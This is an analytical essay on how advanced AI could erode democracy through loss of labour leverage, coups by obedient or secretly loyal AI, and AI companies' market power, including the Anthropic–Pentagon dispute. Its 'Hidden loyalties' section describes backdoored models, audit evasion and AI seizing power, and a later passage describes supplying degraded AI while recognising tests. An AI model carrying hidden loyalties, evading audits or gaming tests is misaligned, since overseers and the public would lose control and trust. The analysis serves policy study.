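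Gun ownership is a poor test of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, though, because in their account people threaten the elite with strikes, riots and sheer numbers. The threat can work if putting down a revolt would be expensive, even if the rebels would lose. Aidt and Jensen's test is much closer to the claim at issue. It seems reasonable to conclude that fear of revolt contributed to many extensions of the vote in Europe, but that nobody has shown it was the main cause of democracy everywhere.

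The evidence that the vote then led to redistribution is weaker. Aidt's *Democratization and the Size of Government* examined Western Europe between 1820 and 1913. Wider suffrage was associated with higher government spending per person. Revenue was lower at middling levels of suffrage than at low or high levels, though that pattern may not have been causal. The results varied a great deal between countries.

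### Soldiers, taxes and schools

Von Knebel finds the need for soldiers a more persuasive explanation than the fear of rebels. Rulers who wanted mass armies had to ask ordinary men to risk their lives, and they could recruit more easily if they offered political rights in return. He cites research by the economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni on how often European countries adopted universal suffrage around major wars.

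Fear of revolt could explain the timing just as well, because wars also produce mutinies and hungry crowds. Germany became a full democracy in 1919, after its armies had collapsed and revolution had broken out. Sweden is a more useful case because it stayed out of the First World War. Its conservatives had no returning soldiers to reward, yet they accepted parliamentary democracy in 1918, during an economic crisis and mass protests by workers. Aidt and Jensen found "some evidence" that war triggered reform, but stronger evidence that revolutionary threats did. Dictatorships, including the Soviet Union, have also had mass armies.

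Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and both kept holding competitive elections. This suggests that their democracies did not depend on conscription. However, both countries still relied on large numbers of volunteers, so their experience does not show what would happen if a government needed hardly any soldiers.

A similar argument holds that rulers needed taxes to pay for wars, and taxpayers demanded a say in government in return. But in Britain, much of the growth in taxation came after Parliament extended the vote. If rulers share power in order to collect taxes, a government with a large income from AI could stop sharing it. But if taxes rise because voters already have power, those voters could decide to tax AI as well.

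The political scientist Carles Boix, whose work von Knebel discusses, adds that elites fear democracy less when they can move their wealth abroad. A factory owner who can relocate has some protection against heavy taxes, but the owner of an oilfield can't move it. AI falls between the two, because a company can move its headquarters and models quite easily, but not its data centres or the power stations that supply them.

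Education is the weakest of these links. Industrial employers needed workers who could read, which gave them a reason to support public schools. But von Knebel points out that the benefits took decades to arrive and that no single employer received much of them. He cites evidence that American states can strengthen their economies by investing in education. This helps explain why a government might build schools, but it doesn't explain why an elite would let the pupils vote as adults.

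In Britain, schooling expanded largely after the vote did. Parliament committed itself to universal education in 1870, three years after the second Reform Act, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% to 100% by 1900. But Acemoglu and Robinson report that primary enrolment in France rose from 51% to 68% under Napoleon III, who had taken power in a coup. Governments that need educated workers may therefore expand schooling without giving people political power.

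Von Knebel warns that all of this research rests on small samples. There have been few democracies for most of history, and industrialisation, wars and extensions of the vote often came close together. Historians may never work out how much each form of dependence contributed. Still, the evidence suggests that several of them supported democracy, and if AI would weaken them all, the argument about AI doesn't depend on which mattered most.

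### What oil has done to democracy

Rentier states, which are funded by oil or other resources, already have little need for their people's work, so they offer a rough test of what happens when this kind of dependence disappears.

The best-known study, the political scientist Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. It found that countries that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, after allowing for other differences between them. The pattern held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for other commodity exports. Ross found tentative support for three explanations: governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on police and soldiers, and their people are less likely to move into the kinds of jobs that have accompanied demands for democracy elsewhere.

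Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this result ten years later in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They argued that comparing countries with one another confuses cause and effect, because a badly governed country may depend on oil when few other industries invest there. Using data going back to 1800, they followed individual countries over time and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Some of their results pointed to a small benefit for democracy.

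Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen then re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil wealth did hinder moves to democracy, but only from the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, but in that decade many governments took control of their oil industries. If this explanation is correct, oil hinders democracy when the money reaches the rulers. Their finding also suggests that oil does more to keep existing autocrats in power than to turn democracies into dictatorships.

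Oil-rich autocrats treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child deaths from 159 to 9 for every 1,000 births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, think that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a serious threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory well, and suggests that rulers who don't fear revolt have less reason to provide for their people.

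Norway is the usual counterexample. It found large oil reserves in 1969, put its oil profits into a public fund, and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. But Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before the oil arrived, and it never became a full rentier state because its government continued to tax a large working population. Its experience shows that a strong democracy can manage sudden wealth, but not whether one could survive after most of its citizens' work had lost its value.

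### From the resource curse to the "intelligence curse"

Some writers on AI call the equivalent danger the "intelligence curse". They reason that governments and companies invest in people partly because people bring in money. A government that builds schools and roads can later tax the workers who use them, and a company that pays well can attract skilled staff. If AI did nearly all the work, spending on people would bring in much less money. Governments might then let schools and other public services decline, which would leave people with even less to bargain with.

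Carvalho suggests that people could speed up this process themselves. If students expect AI to outperform them, they may put less effort into learning, and they will have fewer successful people to learn from. That would make them easier to replace with AI. He thinks twentieth-century elites accepted reforms such as public education partly because workers and owners depended on each other, and he expects elites to have an incentive to undo those reforms once that dependence ends.

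AI could make rulers even less dependent on their people than oil has. An oil state still needs clerks, police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Oil also runs out, which gives even secure rulers a reason to develop their people's skills, while AI systems are likely to keep improving.

AI is less dangerous than oil in another respect. Governments own much of the world's oil, so the profits go straight to them, but the profits from AI go first to private companies. A government that wants the money has to tax those companies or take them over. Until it does, it still needs its ordinary taxpayers. The companies' leaders might become independent of the public before the government does.

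*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this might happen without anyone planning it, through decisions that are each reasonable for the person who makes them. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they could not run without people. Suppose that a company replaces half its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. The dismissed workers have less money to spend, so other companies give less weight to what they want. The workers also pay less tax, so politicians may listen more to the company than to them, and may pass laws that make further automation easier.

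A fair objection is that voters would see this happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would be trying to stop it with the same influence they were losing. That answer is stronger for strikes and consumer boycotts than for elections, because people who lose their jobs can still vote. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether votes can still control governments when most people have almost no other power.

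### Has AI begun to weaken workers' position?

So far there are only early signs. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated in 2024 that workers received about 52% of the world's income, 1.6 percentage points less than in 2004. Much of that decline came before modern AI was widely used. Labour's share is also an imperfect guide to the θ in Acemoglu and Robinson's condition, since some wages go to the very rich and some profits to ordinary people's pensions.

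Studies of AI's effect on workers have found different results. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that, by 2024, AI chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used American payroll records and found in 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by more than a tenth in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Experienced workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. The American result might be an early sign that AI is replacing workers, but it might also partly reflect other changes in hiring. Both studies examined weaker AI systems than the ones companies use today, so they provide little evidence about how much work AI could replace now.

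In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader reason to expect slow change. They distinguish what AI can do in principle from how quickly organisations change the way they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, and many jobs to shift towards supervising it.

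Rapid progress in AI's abilities doesn't refute this view, which is mainly about adoption. But AI spreads through software and can help organisations reorganise, so it might spread much faster than electric motors did. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, slow automation could still end with governments that need very few people, though the public would have more time to respond.

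Partial automation could strengthen some workers for a while. If AI does 90% of the work in a port and a few dozen technicians do the rest, those technicians can shut the port by walking out. But such a small group is a poor substitute for a large workforce, because the port's owner can afford to pay them extremely well, and they may have no reason to use their leverage to help anyone else.

### Could democracy survive without the old dependence?

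Established democracies have supports that nineteenth-century reformers lacked. The political scientist Larry Diamond, quoted in *Our Argument*, thinks democracy becomes truly stable when people value it for its own sake. Retired people provide some evidence for this. They do little paid work and no military service, and nobody expects them to revolt, yet governments compete for their votes and protect their pensions.

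Comparisons between rich democracies also suggest that political institutions matter independently of the threat of revolt. Ova reports that in 2019 the United States, Britain and Finland had almost the same inequality before taxes and benefits, with Gini scores of 0.505, 0.508 and 0.512 (0 means perfect equality). Afterwards, the scores were 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273. Differences in parties, unions and voters' attitudes seem to explain Finland's greater redistribution better than Ova's view that elites redistribute only as much as they must to prevent revolt, because revolution was hardly more likely in Finland than in the United States.

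These examples come from societies in which most adults still work. Retired people have working children and former colleagues who expect to retire, and unions lose their main source of power if strikes no longer disrupt anything. Some of the supports that Acemoglu and Robinson describe could weaken along with the need for labour. Von Knebel cites a 2021 study which found that only about a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once they had begun to slide towards autocracy, and that economic development helps to prevent such a slide but gives no protection once it has started. Law and habit could preserve democracy long after the state stopped needing people's labour, but a country might not get many chances to recover from a serious mistake.

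New technology might also restore some of the public's power. Von Knebel mentions forecasts that autonomous weapons will become cheap enough for people outside governments to obtain, which could make rulers fear revolt again. He adds that this would also give terrorists and criminals dangerous weapons, so few people would choose to protect democracy this way.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests that a better time to act is while people still have power but may later lose it. They then have the strongest reason to turn it into lasting rights, as the British reformers did. Workers today are in that position if AI is going to replace many of them, but they may not realise it. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, which Carvalho cites, 62% of Americans expected AI to have a major effect on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major effect on them personally.

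## How AI could replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse an order

Rulers may need most people's work for decades to come but stop needing the few thousand officials and soldiers who carry out their orders. These officials and soldiers are best placed to stop someone from seizing power.

In March 1920 right-wing troops marched into Berlin and made the politician Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Army commanders refused to defend the elected government, which fled. But senior civil servants wouldn't work for Kapp, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and a general strike shut down the city, so he gave up after four days.

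On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A general later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out. The soldiers moved slowly, 190 members got inside and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited the end of martial law partly to the soldiers and police, who had carried out his orders half-heartedly. The vote was a formal check on the president, but it might not have taken place if the troops had obeyed more readily.

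People sometimes refuse orders they should obey. In 1920 the German army almost ended the country's democracy by refusing to fight the Kapp Putsch, a coup that failed because officials refused to work for its leaders.

### Soldiers and officials who obey one person

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power without anyone else's support, even in an established democracy. They mean AI that beats the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and robots that can replace soldiers. In April 2025 they described such systems as far beyond anything that existed. AI has since improved greatly, but no army has yet replaced its soldiers with robots.

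The first of their three risk factors is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. A president, a general or the head of an AI company could try to create one. This would require institutions to hand over a lot of work to AI, and developers to make the AI put that leader's orders above other rules.

Robots could replace soldiers who might refuse an order even if nobody is planning a coup. Forethought's researchers imagine an army that buys robots in a hurry because a rival power is threatening war. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. A head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to ask for the robots' obedience, which makes the request hard to refuse.

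Copies of one AI system are also more likely than human officers to all obey or all refuse an order. In an invented example, a coup needs 20 officers to obey, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12% (0.9^20). Twenty copies of one AI system would probably all make the same decision, so the chance would stay near 90%. Real officers watch one another and often follow the majority, so the actual difference is smaller. An AI army with sound training would also refuse as a group. Whether the army obeyed would then depend on a few decisions about training instead of the individual judgments of thousands of people.

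This risk factor is the easiest to notice. Legislators can withhold money, judges can intervene, and officials can resign publicly before AI replaces them. The developer may also refuse to build what the leader wants.

Similar dangers arise in civilian government. In 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of hundreds of the president's opponents to investigate. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. Walters then locked it in his safe. An AI system that ran tax audits and obeyed the White House would have opened the cases. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) warn that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton" and so escape the checks that human officials provide. Software could keep a better record of improper orders than Walters did,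 but the record would help only if someone outside the leader's control could read it.

Even with an automated bureaucracy, an autocrat would need some people. The political scientist José Kaire suggests that AI may give autocrats a new class of dependent elites. Traditional elites, such as generals and regional bosses, often have their own followers and can turn on a ruler. The people who run an autocrat's AI systems might have no followers and owe their wealth to state contracts. That would make them safer allies, but they could gain leverage over the ruler if they realised that nobody else could operate the systems.

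### Hidden loyalties

AI could also appear to serve the army or the government while secretly serving someone else. A senior official, an employee or a foreign government could try to arrange this, but Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest danger because they control the systems' training.

In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed that a crude form of hidden loyalty is possible. They trained a model to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behavior. But the behavior depended on a simple trigger, and a loyalty that could survive years of military testing would have to be far more sophisticated.

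The main obstacle to building a hidden loyalty into AI systems is keeping it secret, because it takes a lot of technical work and any of the engineers could tell a journalist. Secrecy becomes easier once AI does the research, because a chief executive could then give the job to AI systems that would obey and not tell anyone. The first disloyal generation could help train the next, and the loyalty could reach military systems years later. An army that inspected the systems it was buying would be doing so long after the important tampering had taken place.

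Methods for detecting hidden loyalties will improve too, and hiding a loyalty may not stay easier than finding one. Forethought worries that outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, and that the company may not let them see the training data or the inner workings of the model.

### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

The remaining risk factor is that a few people could have far better AI than everyone else. Even if no government or army used AI, it could help them plan a takeover, manipulate opinion, find gaps in the constitution or design new weapons. If an army did rely on autonomous weapons, the group might hack those instead.

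This requires a large lead over rivals. Forethought notes that by April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. It expects the number of leading developers to fall as costs rise, and thinks a company whose AI can improve itself might get far ahead of the others. A government could also merge the leading projects into one for security.

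Access may narrow within each company as well. A careful company would keep an AI system that can design biological weapons from the public and from most of its own staff, but its executives would probably keep their access. A sensible precaution against terrorists would therefore leave the most dangerous abilities with the people who already have the most power.

If several developers have similarly capable AI, this route mostly fails, because the others could use theirs to spot an attack and defend against it. A secret private army would be harder still. However clever its designer, it would need materials, factories and somewhere to put the robots, and neighbours and tax inspectors would tend to notice the factories.

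### Company leaders and heads of state

Heads of state and company leaders start with different advantages. A head of state already commands the army and the civil service, so the simplest route is to demand obedient AI openly, preferably during an emergency. But heads of state don't train AI models and may not understand them. A company leader controls the training but has no legal authority over soldiers, and so has to rely on concealment, hacking or secretly built weapons.

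A president who wanted loyal robots and an executive who wanted influence over an army might therefore find each other very useful, as supplier and customer. They could also betray each other. For example, if a company can hide its robots' true loyalty from auditors, it can also hide it from a president, who might pay for an obedient army and receive one that obeys the company.

### Why it might not happen

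Coups in mature democracies are almost unknown. Forethought argues that this is because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If an army were automated, soldiers' loyalty would no longer prevent coups, so we could infer little about future risk from their past rarity. This doesn't show that coups would become common, since politicians would still have to want one, and democracies give ambitious people easier ways to gain power. But South Korea was a prosperous democracy that had held competitive elections for almost four decades when President Yoon sent in troops.

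Armed forces are also cautious about new technology, and generals have little reason to replace themselves with machines that obey only a politician. Fear of falling behind a rival could overcome their caution. A plotter also wouldn't need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when other units stayed out of the way. These counterarguments are convincing about some automation, but much less so about robots that can do everything infantry can. Office work is easier to automate than soldiering, so a leader gradually taking over the civil service seems a more immediate danger than robots surrounding a parliament.

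A would-be dictator might also hesitate to use AI in a coup if nobody fully understands it, because it might not be loyal. Forethought points out that AI with hidden goals might help a plotter win and then take power for itself. But this risk deters only people who doubt the AI's loyalty, and even they might accept it, as many dictators have relied on bodyguards they couldn't fully trust.

### Proposed safeguards

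Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. Military AI currently follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for staying within the law. If AI replaces those operators, it will sometimes have to refuse an order that its commander insists is legal.

Training military AI to refuse unconstitutional orders is difficult. When South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in 2024, he claimed to be using a constitutional power, and a robot at the National Assembly's gates would have had minutes to decide whether he was right. The human soldiers mostly responded to their uncertainty by moving slowly. Developers may find it easier to give military AI a short list of things it must never do on anyone's orders, such as keeping legislators out of the legislature, than to teach it to judge whether an order is constitutional.

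Audits for hidden loyalties would examine the models, their training data and their training code. They would have to cover systems that a company uses only internally, because a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation of models to the next. Forethought also wants security measures that constrain even a company's own senior executives, who can usually overrule security staff.

Buying critical systems from several suppliers limits the harm that one disloyal supplier can do, but makes it more likely that at least one is disloyal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that any given supplier's systems contain a hidden loyalty. An army with one supplier has a 10% chance of being wholly disloyal. An army that buys a fifth of its systems from each of five suppliers has a 41% chance that at least one fifth is disloyal, but less than a 1% chance that most of it is. The disloyal parts might also serve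 different people. Using several suppliers is therefore safer if the loyal units would intervene, but not if a fifth of the army could win before they did. The calculation assumes that the suppliers' faults are unrelated, which would be untrue if all five used the same chips or bought the same software.

A determined leader could try to abolish all of these safeguards. Forethought accepts this but thinks that some of them would be hard for one person to remove, and that people may never consider a coup if no clear opportunity appears.

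AI that follows the law also offers no protection when the law permits something dangerous. Anthropic and the US government had a dispute over this in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

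That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", which can exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions.

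Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, including work unrelated to defence. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei emailed him that the two sides were "very close here".

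The government argued first that voters elect a president, not Amodei, to command the armed forces, and that a company selling trucks to an army doesn't choose where the army drives them. Officials also had a practical worry about needing Anthropic's permission. According to Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to phone them for permission to make an exception. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation, from press reports in the court record, as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection to that use.

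Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, but argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human supervision and that Claude's developers were in a good position to know. Amodei also told officials that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency could legally buy or collect scraps of information about millions of people, but until recently it would have lacked the staff to piece them together. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier.

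Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. In April the appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges' reasoning, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's needs during an active conflict. The two courts then reached opposite results.

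| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law that Congress passed in 2010 | A broader supply chain law from 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
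| Result | Judge Rita Lin ruled the measures illegal | The judges upheld the label by 2 to 1 |

Michael had warned that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", the same concern that Forethought calls hidden loyalties. Lin found no evidence to support this warning. Anthropic couldn't alter a model once the department was running it, or see what users asked it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are poorly understood.

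The appeals court majority thought this missed the point, because the department would always want newer versions and Anthropic would train them. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" at the hearing in May. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The majority's worry about future versions is reasonable, but it would apply to every supplier of advanced AI, including those that agreed to the government's terms.

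On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company complains that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The 2018 label remained in force while the company waited.

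### Who answered to whom

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Anthropic had much less power than that, because its limits existed only in a contract, it had no technical means of enforcing them, and Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. It was like one soldier who refuses to fire while the others stay in line. The accusation would be much more serious against a company whose AI was so far ahead that the government had no alternative.

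The government had the greater power in its relationship with the company. It could cancel contracts, frighten away other customers and threaten to compel the company to work. But it also had to answer for its conduct, at least in part. Lin made officials produce their reasons, which came to one four-page memorandum, and noted that Hegseth's letters to Congress didn't describe any milder measures he had considered. In Bovens's terms, she was a forum that could question the government and impose consequences. The appeals court was also a forum, but it deferred to the government far more.

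The dispute began over whether the military may use AI to watch Americans in bulk or to kill without human supervision. Voters and legislators might be expected to have a say in this, but a company executive and an appointed official negotiated it by emailing each other draft clauses, and neither side had to answer to the public. Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the department could still buy from a company with no limits on these uses. A complete win for the government would not change surveillance law.

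Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security. Soldiers who refuse an order have always risked punishment, but there are a great many soldiers, while only a handful of companies can build the most capable AI. All of those companies have now seen what can happen to one that refuses.

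## How AI companies could turn market position into political power

In 2026 the US government could punish Anthropic and buy AI from other companies. Carvalho describes a series of events that could reverse this relationship, leaving governments unable to risk a dispute with their AI suppliers. Some steps in this worst case are much more plausible than others.

### From high costs to government dependence

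Training a leading model is very expensive, but a company that has trained one can sell it all over the world. Suppose, to use invented figures, that training costs $10 billion and serving each customer costs $1,000. A company with 10 million customers needs $2,000 from each to break even, while a company with 1 million needs $11,000. The larger company can therefore charge far less, and the market may have room for only a few suppliers. Because the same model can do accounting, legal work and customer support, those suppliers could serve many industries at once.

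Governments then have reasons to help AI companies. Carvalho thinks Western leaders fear losing to China and need economic growth to pay for pensions and health care as their populations age. He expects them to exempt the companies from rules on land use, energy, copyright and privacy, and to help pay for development. He saw early signs of this when he wrote in January 2025. The Department of Defense had doubled its funding for AI research in four years, and the White House had just hosted the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion joint venture to build AI infrastructure.

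Officials might also limit competition deliberately. If they want their country to reach AGI first, they care most about its best model, so they may back a few leading companies and neglect cheaper competitors that trail them. They would also want to guard those companies against spies, since a model is a large set of numbers that a thief can copy remotely. Carvalho calls the resulting partnership between companies and the state "the AI complex".

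State backing would let these companies borrow cheaply and buy other businesses, including chipmakers, power suppliers and firms that sell AI products. Buying control can cost much less than buying whole companies. Carvalho imagines an investor who buys 51% of a $100 billion company and has it buy 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each. Each of those then buys 51% of ten $1 billion companies. The investor then controls companies worth $300 billion with a stake worth about $90 billion.

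Eventually governments come to depend on the AI companies for money and security. If AI replaces many workers, income tax receipts fall just as more people need support. The government has to tax the AI companies instead, and Carvalho expects them to demand a say in how it spends the money, on top of the influence they gain from lobbying and campaign spending. Countries without AI companies of their own would be worse off. An American company could keep its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its French subsidiary for using it. If the subsidiary earned $100 million and paid $90 million in fees, France could tax only $10 million. France might also need American AI to defend itself against cyberattacks and new weapons.

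This last link seems the weakest, at least for the US government. A government may be tempted to take over a company that provides much of its revenue, as happened to foreign oil companies in the 1970s. The dispute with Anthropic only partly supports Carvalho's account, because officials favoured some AI companies over others but didn't depend on any one of them. A government would have much less freedom if one company were far ahead or if the leading companies acted together.

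### Charging customers who can't easily leave

Private customers could lose their bargaining power sooner. Once a customer has reorganised its business around one supplier, that supplier can demand better terms for itself. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Suppose an insurer pays $10 million a year for people to process its claims. An AI company offers to do the work for $4 million a year. The insurer accepts, rebuilds its software around the AI and dismisses the staff. Hiring and training new staff would now cost $5 million, on top of $10 million a year in pay. Over five years, going back would cost $55 million, or $11 million a year. The AI company can therefore raise its price to almost $11 million a year, more than the insurer paid before it automated, before the insurer would gain by leaving.

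The insurer is much safer if it can use another AI system. Suppose switching costs $1 million and an equally good rival also charges $4 million a year. The insurer could also use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Running it would cost $4 million a year, but its extra mistakes would cost another $2 million.

| The insurer's best alternative | Cost over five years | Most the AI company can charge |
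|---|---|---|
| Hire people again | $55 million | $11 million a year |
| Run a weaker open-weight model | $31 million | $6.2 million a year |
| Buy from an equally good rival | $21 million | $4.2 million a year |

A single independent rival removes most of the danger in this example. Carvalho accepts that large-scale hold-up requires the leading AI companies to act together. He thinks this would be easier if the government had limited their number and exempted them from parts of competition law. Even without collusion, high switching costs could leave customers stuck with their provider. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that an alternative product is not enough unless people can switch to it in practice.

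The insurer could insist on a five-year price before dismissing anyone. That would help, but it is hard to specify in a contract how good a supplier's AI must be in four years' time. A mild form of hold-up may already exist in office software. The AI Now Institute points out that cloud companies have automatically added AI features to business customers' subscriptions and raised the price. A business with years of documents in one system may find it easier to pay than to switch.

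*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI replaces some workers while other workers build it. In the model, a monopolist charges more than competing companies would, so businesses adopt AI more slowly, the economy produces less, and AI displaces fewer workers. If democracy depends partly on employers' need for workers, an AI monopoly could protect democracy for a time by slowing their displacement, even if it also threatens democracy by turning its market position into political power.

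The model also suggests when a government might come to depend on taxes from the monopolist. Early on, the company's profits are too small to compensate displaced workers, so the government must tax other workers too. As AI improves, the government could support displaced workers by taxing only those profits, but it would then have to worry about what the company might demand in return.

### Refusing access or supplying worse AI

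A supplier of something essential can punish its opponents by refusing to serve them, and Carvalho suggests that AI companies could do this. Refusing to serve a whole country would resemble a national strike, because businesses there would lose much of their workforce at once.

China has used similar leverage with gallium, a metal used in chips. It produces about 99% of the world's primary supply, began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains why refusing to supply an input can be a much stronger threat than raising its price. The effect of a price rise depends on the input's share of the product's cost. If gallium makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by only 0.1%, but a manufacturer with no gallium can't make the chip at all. Similarly, a hospital might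 spend 1% of its budget on AI and be unable to run its wards without it.

Everyone can see a refusal, which is a drawback for the company because the victim can complain to the press, go to court and warn other customers. Carvalho therefore also considers a quieter method, in which the company supplies an opponent with slightly worse AI than everyone else's and the opponent might never be able to prove it.

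Small disadvantages can add up. Suppose worse AI reduces an engineering firm's output by 1% each year compared with what it would otherwise have produced, and the losses compound. After ten years, the firm would produce about 90.4% (0.99^10) of what it could have, though no single year's loss would look suspicious. But losses compound only if each year's damage carries over, perhaps because the firm has less to invest or customers leave for good. If worse AI just made the firm 1% less productive, it would still produce 99% of what it could have in the tenth year.

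The firm could try to detect the difference by comparing its AI with a competitor's. If the normal version completed 90% of tasks correctly and the worse one 89%, the firm would need to test each on about 15,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of noticing. A large firm could run that many tests, but it would find it harder to get access to the normal version, especially if the supplier could recognise a test and temporarily provide better service.

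Customers who run AI on their own computers, as the Department of Defense did with Claude, have more protection, though a supplier can still withhold later versions. Carvalho gives no example of an AI company secretly punishing a customer in this way. Doing so would be risky while customers had alternatives, since one leaked email could drive many of them away.

### How automated research could widen a lead

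These forms of leverage work best for a company that stays ahead of its competitors, and AI that does AI research could help it stay there. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that better algorithms have been reducing the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of about three each year. People have done most of the research behind these algorithms. If AI could do it, a company could run many thousands of artificial researchers, use their discoveries to build better ones, and repeat the process.

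Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its closest rival when automated research doubles its speed. If the rival never automates its research, the lead grows by a year's worth of ordinary progress every year. If the rival also doubles its speed three months later, the lead stops growing at six months' worth of ordinary progress. The difference in ability has then doubled, even though the rival still needs only three months to reach the leader's current level.

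The leading company might gain more by keeping its best AI for its own use, because rivals could not then use it in their research. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend keeping frontier AI available to many parties, both within and across countries, to prevent extreme concentrations of power.

Several things could limit the leader's advantage. Researchers change jobs and take ideas with them, and rivals learn from published work. Artificial researchers would also need chips to run experiments, and a company with a million of them might have too few chips to keep most of them working. A chip shortage would slow everyone down, but it would favour the companies that already had the most chips.

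### How concentrated the industry is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A market split equally among four companies scores 2,500 (4 × 25²), and a monopoly scores 10,000. US competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

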